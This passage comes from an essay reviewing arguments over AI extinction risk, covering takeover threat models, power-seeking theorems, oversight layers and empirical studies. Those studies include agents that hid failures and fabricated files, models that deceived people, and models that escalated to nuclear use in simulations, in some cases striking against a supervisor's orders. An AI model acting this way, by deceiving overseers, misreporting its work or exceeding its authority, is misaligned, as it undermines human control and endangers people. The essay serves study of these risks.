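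RAND has studied loss of control separately. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes exercises about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted faster ways of analysing such an attack, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. So although Vermeer has doubts about extinction, he does not dismiss the possibility that AI agents could escape human control. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control, so the Observatory's argument is about what later systems might do.

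The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a lot about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory considers this far too relaxed. RAND's findings don't settle the disagreement, because whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on the size of the risk, which the study by design did not estimate.

### Capability without power

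The Observatory's reply works only if advanced AI systems could take control from people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are likely to keep control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant, and it does not mean predictable either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn policymakers against the false comfort of prediction and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

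Their argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change in the world. Suppose an AI model can run an electricity grid perfectly in a simulation. Before it runs a real one, somebody has to turn it into a product, connect it to the equipment, win the engineers' trust and satisfy a regulator. Any of these people can insist that the system only makes recommendations, that it controls a single substation, or that a person can always switch it off. A better model released next month would have no more power over the grid until someone granted it.

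Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and expect each stage to move at its own speed. In a set of slides, Narayanan gives programming as an example. Large language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals who used the editors to make simple apps. He and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also distrust exam scores and benchmarks as a guide to economic effects, because these measure progress in methods rather than how useful a product is.

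If this view is right, the combined argument becomes doubtful well before the final step that RAND examined. Autonomy and access to weapons both depend partly on what people allow, so greater intelligence would not automatically bring either. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which people and organisations have primary control, and a growing share of people's jobs consists of controlling AI. This control would not depend on perfect alignment, because organisations could also audit and monitor AI systems, limit their permissions and keep people in charge of the most serious decisions.

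This argument is most persuasive for institutions that have to answer for their mistakes, and less so where nobody's approval is needed. The company that develops a model, for example, can use it for its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. The essay also rests on assumptions that many researchers worried about AI risk reject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) incoherent as people usually describe it. They also reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves extremely quickly, so they do not try to look beyond the world they describe. They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

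They also describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so their essay supports only limited conclusions about extinction. Someone could accept their account of the most likely future and still think, as Carlsmith did in 2021, that there is a 5% chance of something much worse. To argue for a lower figure, they would have to show that adoption would be slow and humans would stay in control even in the less likely scenarios.

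*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, finds significant flaws in it and argues that proper governance and technical progress on alignment are both urgent. Technical progress matters even if AI spreads slowly, partly because capability can sometimes produce power. A system good enough at finding flaws in software may be able to get permissions that nobody gave it, and one good enough at persuasion may talk someone into granting them. The engineers in the electricity example can limit the system only if they can tell what it is doing and their restrictions hold. Such safeguards may well work, but slow adoption does not remove the need for them.

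Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made a related distinction in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They said their argument about slow adoption applied to the labour market and not to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

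They were writing about human attackers, but the same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI that acts against its operators' wishes. If it could break into the computers of a hospital or an army, it would not have to wait for them to adopt it. The argument that slow adoption protects against extinction therefore does not cover such cases.

Their argument is partly historical. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained a lot from these tools, because they had the same software as the attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were not painless, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. But a website can be back online the next day. Early attacks that kill people do far more harm before defenders can learn from them,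 and nobody could learn from an attack that killed everybody.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skills as well as information, and that each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system working through people. They want governments to strengthen these defences now, but describe the policy response so far as underwhelming.

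## The view that no particular route is needed

RAND's researchers studied three ways of killing everyone and found serious obstacles to each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, think a capable enough system with harmful aims would find some decisive way to win, whether or not people had thought of it. On their view, nuclear weapons and pathogens are only examples, and ruling one out would not make people much safer.

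In another version of the view, the AI system need not be so intelligent, because people may supply whatever it lacks, whether harmful aims, autonomy or weapons. These people might be terrorists, an army, or a whole society that slowly comes to depend on AI.

### Decisive advantage

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, bases his case on decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever has it can defeat everyone else. An AI system that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon has such a lead, but making a lot of money on the stock market is not enough.

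He argues that the main obstacle to such an advantage is very likely thinking deeply and well enough. A system would also need money and labour, but he expects it to get both over the internet, by acquiring money anonymously and hiring people without meeting them. He adds that people have often gained new abilities by understanding the physical world better, such as lighting homes with electricity and releasing huge amounts of energy through nuclear fission. A mind that understood more than we do would presumably gain others, including some that nobody can name today.

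Soares also expects the benefits of better thinking to arrive in jumps. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If AI systems crossed a gap like that quickly, people might see only harmless failures until shortly before a system could win. In reply, Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing but doubted that technology in general advances in such jumps. The first aeroplanes travelled only hundreds of feet, and it took time before aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic.

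People would have a harder task than a misaligned AI would. Soares thinks they have to carry out a "pivotal action" that would stop anyone from ever releasing a system that could destroy the world, and do so without ruining the future themselves. An AI that cares nothing for people can choose from a much wider range of cruder plans.

If this view is right, weapons access is hardly a separate condition. In the chain rule, the probability that a system with harmful aims and autonomy also gets weapons would be close to 1. Autonomy would add little uncertainty either, because a system that could outthink everyone could probably gain both autonomy and weapons. Nearly all the uncertainty would be about whether anyone builds such a system and what its aims are.

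### From 5% to 77%

Soares put his own figures into Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument. The last column shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he accepted only the Soares figure in that row.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with this figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 35% | 95% | 12% |
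| Those systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% | |

The largest disagreement is about what happens after someone deploys misaligned systems, and it may come partly from different definitions. Soares replaced Carlsmith's concept of an APS system with his own, which covers only systems that can think deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies. He admits that this may have affected his third figure. Such a system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that only beats the best humans at business strategy, so the 95% and the 20% are partly answers to different questions.

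They also disagree about whether humanity would get a second chance. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so warnings would be rare. He expects people to waste any warning they do get. He estimated that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion, and he bet that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on the riskiest pathogen research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that produced strong reactions against nuclear power. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds but thought it very unlikely that a system would be capable of that much harm and no more.

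Soares's own figures imply about a 77% probability of this catastrophe. Of the remaining 23 points, 15 come from the chance that APS systems will not be possible by 2070, which would be later than he expects. He suspected that 77% was too low, partly because he might have committed the multi-stage fallacy himself.

### How much depends on unknown means

Carlsmith asked Soares what means would be decisive. When he tried to work out takeover stories, speculative technology and almost unlimited hacking ability seemed uniquely frightening, and without them he found that "the stories get harder to tell". A system that relied on persuasion, economic productivity or captured conventional weapons would leave its opponents many more ways to fight back. Soares answered that unlimited hacking and various technologies more advanced than today's would easily be enough. That may be true, but it does not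 address what a system could do without them. Carlsmith conceded that the biggest danger might come from things nobody has thought of yet.

Worrying about unknown means is reasonable up to a point. Yudkowsky often compares facing a superhuman AI to playing chess against a much stronger program, where a player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But chess players know how strong the program is from thousands of earlier games, and both sides start with equal pieces. With a large enough handicap, even a perfect player loses. Humanity would start with all the armies, factories and power stations, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superhuman AI. Our failure to foresee the route wouldn't protect us, but we can't infer from the analogy whether better thinking would overcome such a handicap.

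The argument is also hard to test by looking for routes. RAND's failure to find a conclusive one is only weak evidence against it, since Yudkowsky and Soares would expect people to miss what a superior mind could find. It could be stronger evidence against the argument if AI abilities kept growing smoothly, or if slow experiments held back even very clever systems. Carlsmith gave an example of slow research in a discussion with Soares about timelines. He thought it plausible that more than 50 years of good neuroscience had brought researchers less than halfway to emulating a human brain, because the work takes so much drudgery and data-gathering. If developing new weapons is similar, better thinking would speed up the work but could not replace all of it.

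Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, and they want development halted. The book includes a fictional account of an AI takeover, which they offer as an illustration, not a prediction.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that their case depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly, and that the book does too little to show this will happen. If progress is gradual, researchers can study weaker systems and learn how to handle stronger ones. A defender could reply that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system strong enough to win, and lessons from weaker systems might fail then. That possibility is a good reason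 not to rely on those lessons, but it does not justify the near-certainty in the book's title.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also leave the route to extinction open, but they ask how humanity could survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

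In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The paper compares these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up, so humanity survives if any one layer works.

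They see problems with every layer. AI systems might get around a technical plateau by improving themselves, or millions of systems no cleverer than people might together be powerful enough to be dangerous. A ban would require rivals to give up something each badly wants. Alignment requires only that a system be indifferent to people, since one interested only in abstract mathematics might leave them alone. But even an indifferent system would compete with people for resources and might resist their control. If it left the Earth, developers would go back to work on one they could use.

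Cappelen and colleagues argue against relying on oversight mainly because small risks accumulate over the few thousand years they consider. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. They hope AI could help improve safety, but they expect that new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them.

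To calculate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t is the chance of a technical plateau, c the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, a the chance of alignment if neither plateau happens, and o the chance that oversight works if all of these fail. The paper compares this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves humanity and four tails destroy it. It gives the following examples.

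| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, which the strong optimist puts only about three times as high as the pessimist does. The paper also considers someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. It puts that person's estimate of the chance of destruction between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.

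Cappelen and colleagues conclude that there is a significant chance of destruction, at least 5% or so. To show how hard it is to avoid this conclusion, they suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. Anyone who puts the total risk below 5% must then give at least a 75% chance to survival through alignment or oversight. They call this quite a strong attitude, but someone reaches 75% by giving alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails. Getting the total risk below 1% takes more confidence, about 68% for each of the four layers.

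These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because his estimate stops at 2070. The philosophers also count outcomes other than extinction as destruction, including a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude futures where AI systems hold political power but people still have a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

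### Who has to explain what

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, who have to explain how humanity will survive and can't just criticise stories about its destruction. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says more bluntly that decision-makers under this approach start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then look for outcomes in which something saves it.

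It is fair to ask sceptics what they expect to happen. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible because people will keep AI under control must believe that this control will last, and asking how humanity will survive makes that belief explicit. But the probabilities of survival and destruction must add up to 100%, whichever we estimate first. If shifting the burden of proof changes the answer, the list of ways to survive or the list of ways to be destroyed is probably incomplete.

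Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the list of survival stories is incomplete. Because there may be ways to survive that nobody has listed, he treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, so Dung recommends using both. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, which Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add as a fifth. Aligned systems might keep misaligned ones in check, or bargain with them and secure a share of resources for humanity. But the aligned systems might also lose a war, especially if alignment made them less capable. If this fifth story had a 50% chance of working when the others failed, every total in the table would halve.

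The philosophers accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, where an unlisted reason would be surprising. But we have much less reason to think that their own list is nearly complete, because we have no experience of civilisations dealing with AI far more capable than themselves, as we do of guests missing parties.

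In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects to the starting assumption, saying that the paper does not show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. The philosophers agree in their reply that rivals often coexist, as states do, but point out that states deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a much stronger AI. They also say that they meant to show only that alignment is less likely to succeed, not that it will fail. That is a reasonable defence, but the same standard should apply to sceptics, who would not have to prove that any one layer will work.

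The paper has no separate layer for the difficulty of killing everyone. It sets aside how AI would destroy humanity and defines extremely powerful systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten human survival, so doubts like RAND's would have to go under the technical plateau layer. But the paper's arguments against a plateau, such as self-improving AI and growing computing power, have little bearing on whether anyone could find and kill isolated survivors. An estimate of extinction risk alone should multiply the paper's totals by the chance that destruction, in the paper's broad sense, would mean everyone's death.

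Soares would object that the model is too optimistic. He suggests that survival might require several things together, such as 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive with one of these missing. The philosophers avoid the issue by defining each layer as sufficient for survival. A ban, for example, counts as a cultural plateau only if it protects people for thousands of years, which is much less likely than a ban that lasts 20 years.

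The framing is a fair way to find hidden assumptions. But using it to settle the argument favours those who fear AI, because anything missing from the list counts as a reason to expect destruction.

### Misuse by a person

Suppose a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible asks an AI system for help. The system does not need to be misaligned, because the terrorist supplies the harmful aims and the system may do exactly what its user intends. It may not need to act autonomously either, because people can carry out the plan themselves. The only remaining condition is access to weapons, which the terrorist can gain with uplift from the system.

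This route requires less of the AI but more of the attacker, who must want a catastrophe and be able to organise one. Many people have wanted to commit mass murder, but very few have wanted to kill everyone, including their friends and themselves. Terrorists with a political cause need survivors to give in to their demands. Misuse could therefore make a mass-casualty attack much more likely while adding far less to the risk of extinction.

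Misuse is also a problem for the four-layer model. An obedient AI system may have no wish to destroy humanity, so oversight designed to detect systems with that goal would miss it. Alignment would help only if the system's goals led it to refuse to help. Cappelen and colleagues deal with misuse by counting something as a technical plateau only if it rules out systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether on their own or in a terrorist's hands. They allow that if AI gave only slight help to an already powerful terrorist group, one could count the result as destruction by something other than AI.

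### Military delegation

An army might give an AI system permission to choose targets or launch weapons. The system would then not have to obtain a weapon, so the practical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan count on to slow an attacker down would protect nobody. A disaster would not require harmful aims either. If the system mistook a false alarm for an attack and fired, it could start a war that served neither its operators' aims nor its own. The army would also have granted the system much of the autonomy that the combined argument requires.

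Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlling weapons and large parts of the economy. Competition between these systems and people could then end in destruction. Harmful aims would matter again here, but no single system would need to be smarter than a person.

Commanders might delegate even if they knew the risks. Soares describes a team that deploys an unsafe system because a state already has a copy and is using it even more recklessly. Carlsmith called this "pretty imaginable", but he doubted that any military would give the first advanced system it got control of all its nuclear weapons. He expected bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology to cause long delays, as they have with self-driving cars. Armies could also require a person to approve each launch, though Cappelen and colleagues warn that this person might fail to notice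 or stop a dangerous action.

Delegation would make a nuclear war easier to start, but if RAND is right about survivors, such a war would probably still not cause extinction.

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without meeting any of the three conditions. In their reply to critics, the philosophers mention that the United States and China might fight such a war because of their race to build AI, before either had developed a powerful system. Keeping AI systems away from weapons would not prevent that war.

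### Gradual accumulation of harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two kinds of catastrophe. Her decisive hypothesis is that extremely advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects, which is the kind of catastrophe Soares fears. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

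The disruptions she has in mind are mostly familiar. AI systems can spread false information, manipulate people, help criminals attack computers, extend surveillance and put people out of work. Each might be manageable alone, but they can make one another worse. For instance, people who no longer trust their government or the news may ignore warnings during a later emergency, and a shock that would once have been minor could then spread from one system to the next.

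On this view, no single AI system has to meet any of the three conditions. No system needs harmful aims or long plans, and nobody has to use a weapon of mass destruction. Some harms may come from criminals and others from companies selling a useful product.

Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. While reserves were still high enough, a struggling bank could borrow from others, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. By the time the weakness became obvious, the whole system was fragile. She concludes that accidents may give poor warning of accumulating harms. She suggests testing how well social systems would withstand shocks, as central banks now do with commercial banks.

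She also argues that a technical plateau might not save humanity, because weaker AI systems can still do harm that accumulates if people use them everywhere. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already allows for this. In their model, weak systems that caused extinction over hundreds of years would count as powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent, but a plateau then requires much more than a halt in technical progress, so anyone who accepts the reply should think a plateau less likely.

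Evidence of the individual harms is easier to find than evidence of a collapse. Financial crises have done great damage, but economies have usually recovered, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires an irreversible collapse. Even that might not kill everyone. Accumulated harm might contribute to extinction mainly by making other routes easier. For example, RAND's researchers expected isolation to save people from a pandemic, but isolation would be harder to achieve in a society where few people believed what they were told.

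## Whether advanced AI would have harmful aims and act on them

An AI system that attacks people on its own initiative must have harmful aims, but "harmful aims" can mean at least four things. A system that runs a company's factories might have an unintended aim, such as making its production figures look good even when the goods are useless. It might seek power to achieve that aim, for example by breaking into other firms' computers to take over their machines. It might accept mass death as a side effect and keep the factories running while they poisoned a city's water. Or it might aim at extinction and try to kill everyone, perhaps only because people could switch it off.

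The arguments described so far depend on different claims from this list. Carlsmith's requires only that AI systems have unintended aims and seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares's also requires that the system accept mass death, which is easy to believe of a system that cares nothing for people. RAND's weapons scenarios require the system to aim for human extinction, so the combined argument does too whenever it relies on them. Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse scenario requires none of the four claims.

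The first factor in the chain rule depends heavily on which claim is chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks a system has a 90% chance of having some unintended aim, a 30% chance of seeking power over people if it has such an aim, a 30% chance of accepting mass death if it seeks power, and a 20% chance of aiming at extinction if it accepts mass death. Their probability of "harmful aims" could then be 90%, 27%, 8% or a little under 2%.

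### From almost any aim to power

The main reason to expect power-seeking is the instrumental argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the premises, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems will be agents, with goals and beliefs about the world, and will do whatever they believe best achieves their goals.
2. Power helps with almost any goal.
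3. So agents that are good at choosing means will tend to seek power, even if their goals have nothing to do with power.
4. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
5. Alignment is difficult, or at least developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it.
6. An agent with superhuman abilities that sought power could cause a catastrophe.

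Tarsney gives several possible reasons for the last step. The agent might succeed and leave people with no say over their future. It might use its power for a goal that happens to be fatal to us, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. It might also wipe people out or enslave them so that they could never threaten its power. This is the only one of these cases in which it might aim at extinction.

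Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument. He is unsure whether alignment will be hard, and he defends only a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals.

### Wanting power and wanting enough of it

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument are too quick to infer what an agent would do from what would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he separates three theses. Goal Realization holds that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its defenders often argue only for Goal Realization.

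Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

Misalignment alone doesn't imply seriously harmful aims, since even a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned. Those who expect worse often point to badly specified goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to reduce suffering. He concludes that systems able to understand language will not interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's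 example requires.

That seems right about the example. The example is weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system that understood morality but didn't care about it could give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that a system can understand morality without being motivated to act on it, but says that anyone who expects this to happen has to argue for it.

### What the theorems prove

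Some researchers have tried to put the instrumental argument on a mathematical footing. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define its power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect from that state onward. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely they are. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

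Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that agents therefore tend to do better by keeping their options open. Shutdown is the extreme case of losing options, since a system that has shut down stays shut down.

A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or settle permanently in one of three other states, all equally quick to reach. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the agent would avoid shutdown in the other 18.

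Thorstad objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

He also questions whether this counting can predict what a real agent will do. A person who meets an old lady trying to cross the road could help her, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values that a decent person gives to these actions would rank a crime highest, but a decent person is still unlikely to commit one, because their upbringing did not shape their values at random. Developers do not choose an AI system's values at random either.

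In one example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. In the small example, if nine harmless states replaced shutdown, one of them would have the highest reward in three-quarters of all reward assignments. Either developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same to it, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour. This is a convincing objection to the counting argument, though an agent might still avoid shutdown for reasons unrelated to the number of states.

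An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is more relevant to whether an AI would accept mass death. It divides the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity. An agent that is indifferent to a region takes its resources whenever they would serve the agent's goals better elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region still takes them if it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. For example, if the agent counted the ruin of the human region as a loss of at most 10 and could gain 12 by using the resources elsewhere, it would take them from people.

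Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that it is not news that an agent may destroy things it cares little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. If an agent does care about people, its designers could give the human region a high weight, and it would then direct resources towards people. So the model shows that whether a power-seeking system would accept mass death depends on how much it cared about people compared with its other goals. How much a real system would care depends on its training and cannot be determined from the mathematics.

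### When power is worth having

Tarsney gives the best reply to Thorstad, giving up the weakest parts of the instrumental argument but keeping an important part. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about and asks which of two options it would be more likely to choose. If one option lets the agent do everything the other allows and more, it has no reason to prefer the more limited one. In that sense power is useful whatever the goal, and under idealised conditions the same reasoning applies to survival and free information.

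But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives the agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves a one-in-twelve chance of the outcome it dislikes. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, because 25% is better than one in nine. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

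Absolute power is different, because an agent that had it could bring about the outcome it most wanted. Tarsney finds that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that try to maximise the value of the outcome, unless pursuing it meant giving up a great deal or they could already expect to do very well without it. But in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, the fact that power is useful may be of little help in predicting what AI agents will do.

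The instrumental argument is most persuasive in the future that Soares expects, where one system could defeat everyone else. It is much less persuasive in the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, where organisations limit what each system can do. Anyone using the chain rule should therefore expect the probability of harmful aims to vary with how much autonomy and access a system could gain.

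Tarsney does not fully answer Thorstad's main objection that developers know something about the goals they are training for. He also does not say how often an agent that seeks power for itself would want to take power away from others. The disagreement depends mainly on how well training works, and there is some evidence on that question.

### What current systems do

*Unintended aims* are the easiest of the four to find. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence in 2023 that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. An agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Going round in circles scored the most points, so the agent did that instead of finishing the race, even though it crashed and caught fire. A healthcare system that came into use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill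 they were. Unequal access to care meant lower spending on Black patients, so the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

The review also cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from their intended goals than weaker ones, sometimes abruptly. If this happens generally, good behaviour in today's systems is only limited evidence that future systems will behave well. But as of 2023, there was no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

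More recently, researchers have tested for deception, which matters because people can correct a system's aims only if they can find out what it is doing. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 popular language models tasks to carry out as agents, with obstacles in the way. The agents typically hid their failures. They guessed at results, ran simulations they had no basis for, used other sources when the right ones were unavailable, and made up files. When the researchers changed the instructions to discourage this behaviour, the agents did it only slightly less often.

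Some of these cases may be ordinary errors, since language models also make things up when they have nothing to hide. Others suggest that the agents learned in training to produce work that looks finished, whether or not it is. That would be an unintended aim, but an agent can pursue it without gaining any power.

*DecepEval* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,500 test cases in 28 professional fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Each case has a neutral version and one meant to induce deception, so researchers can measure the effect of the inducement. If a model deceives only when induced to, developers may be able to remove much of the danger by changing how they use it. Deception in the neutral version would be more worrying, because ordinary users could encounter it.

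The unauthorised actions that AI agents took in 2026 are closer to power-seeking than a made-up file is. But an agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is not necessarily seeking power over people, and certainly not as much power as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have to use simulations to learn whether an AI system would accept mass death. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had eight AI-run nations interact without human oversight. In each simulation, one of five older models ran all eight nations, and a separate model determined the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation,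 but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 14,400 simulations of 12 models. The test created conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest. For example, an agent might be able to complete its task only by doing something terrible. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and models with better reasoning were no safer. In some simulations, an agent launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

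The disobedience is more troubling than the strike itself, because armies would rely on human supervisors as one of their main safeguards. But Xu and colleagues designed their test to bring out such behaviour, so however many simulations they ran, its frequency there is weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

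| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself, so 7% is one case out of 14 and 14% is two. To imitate accidents, the rules occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

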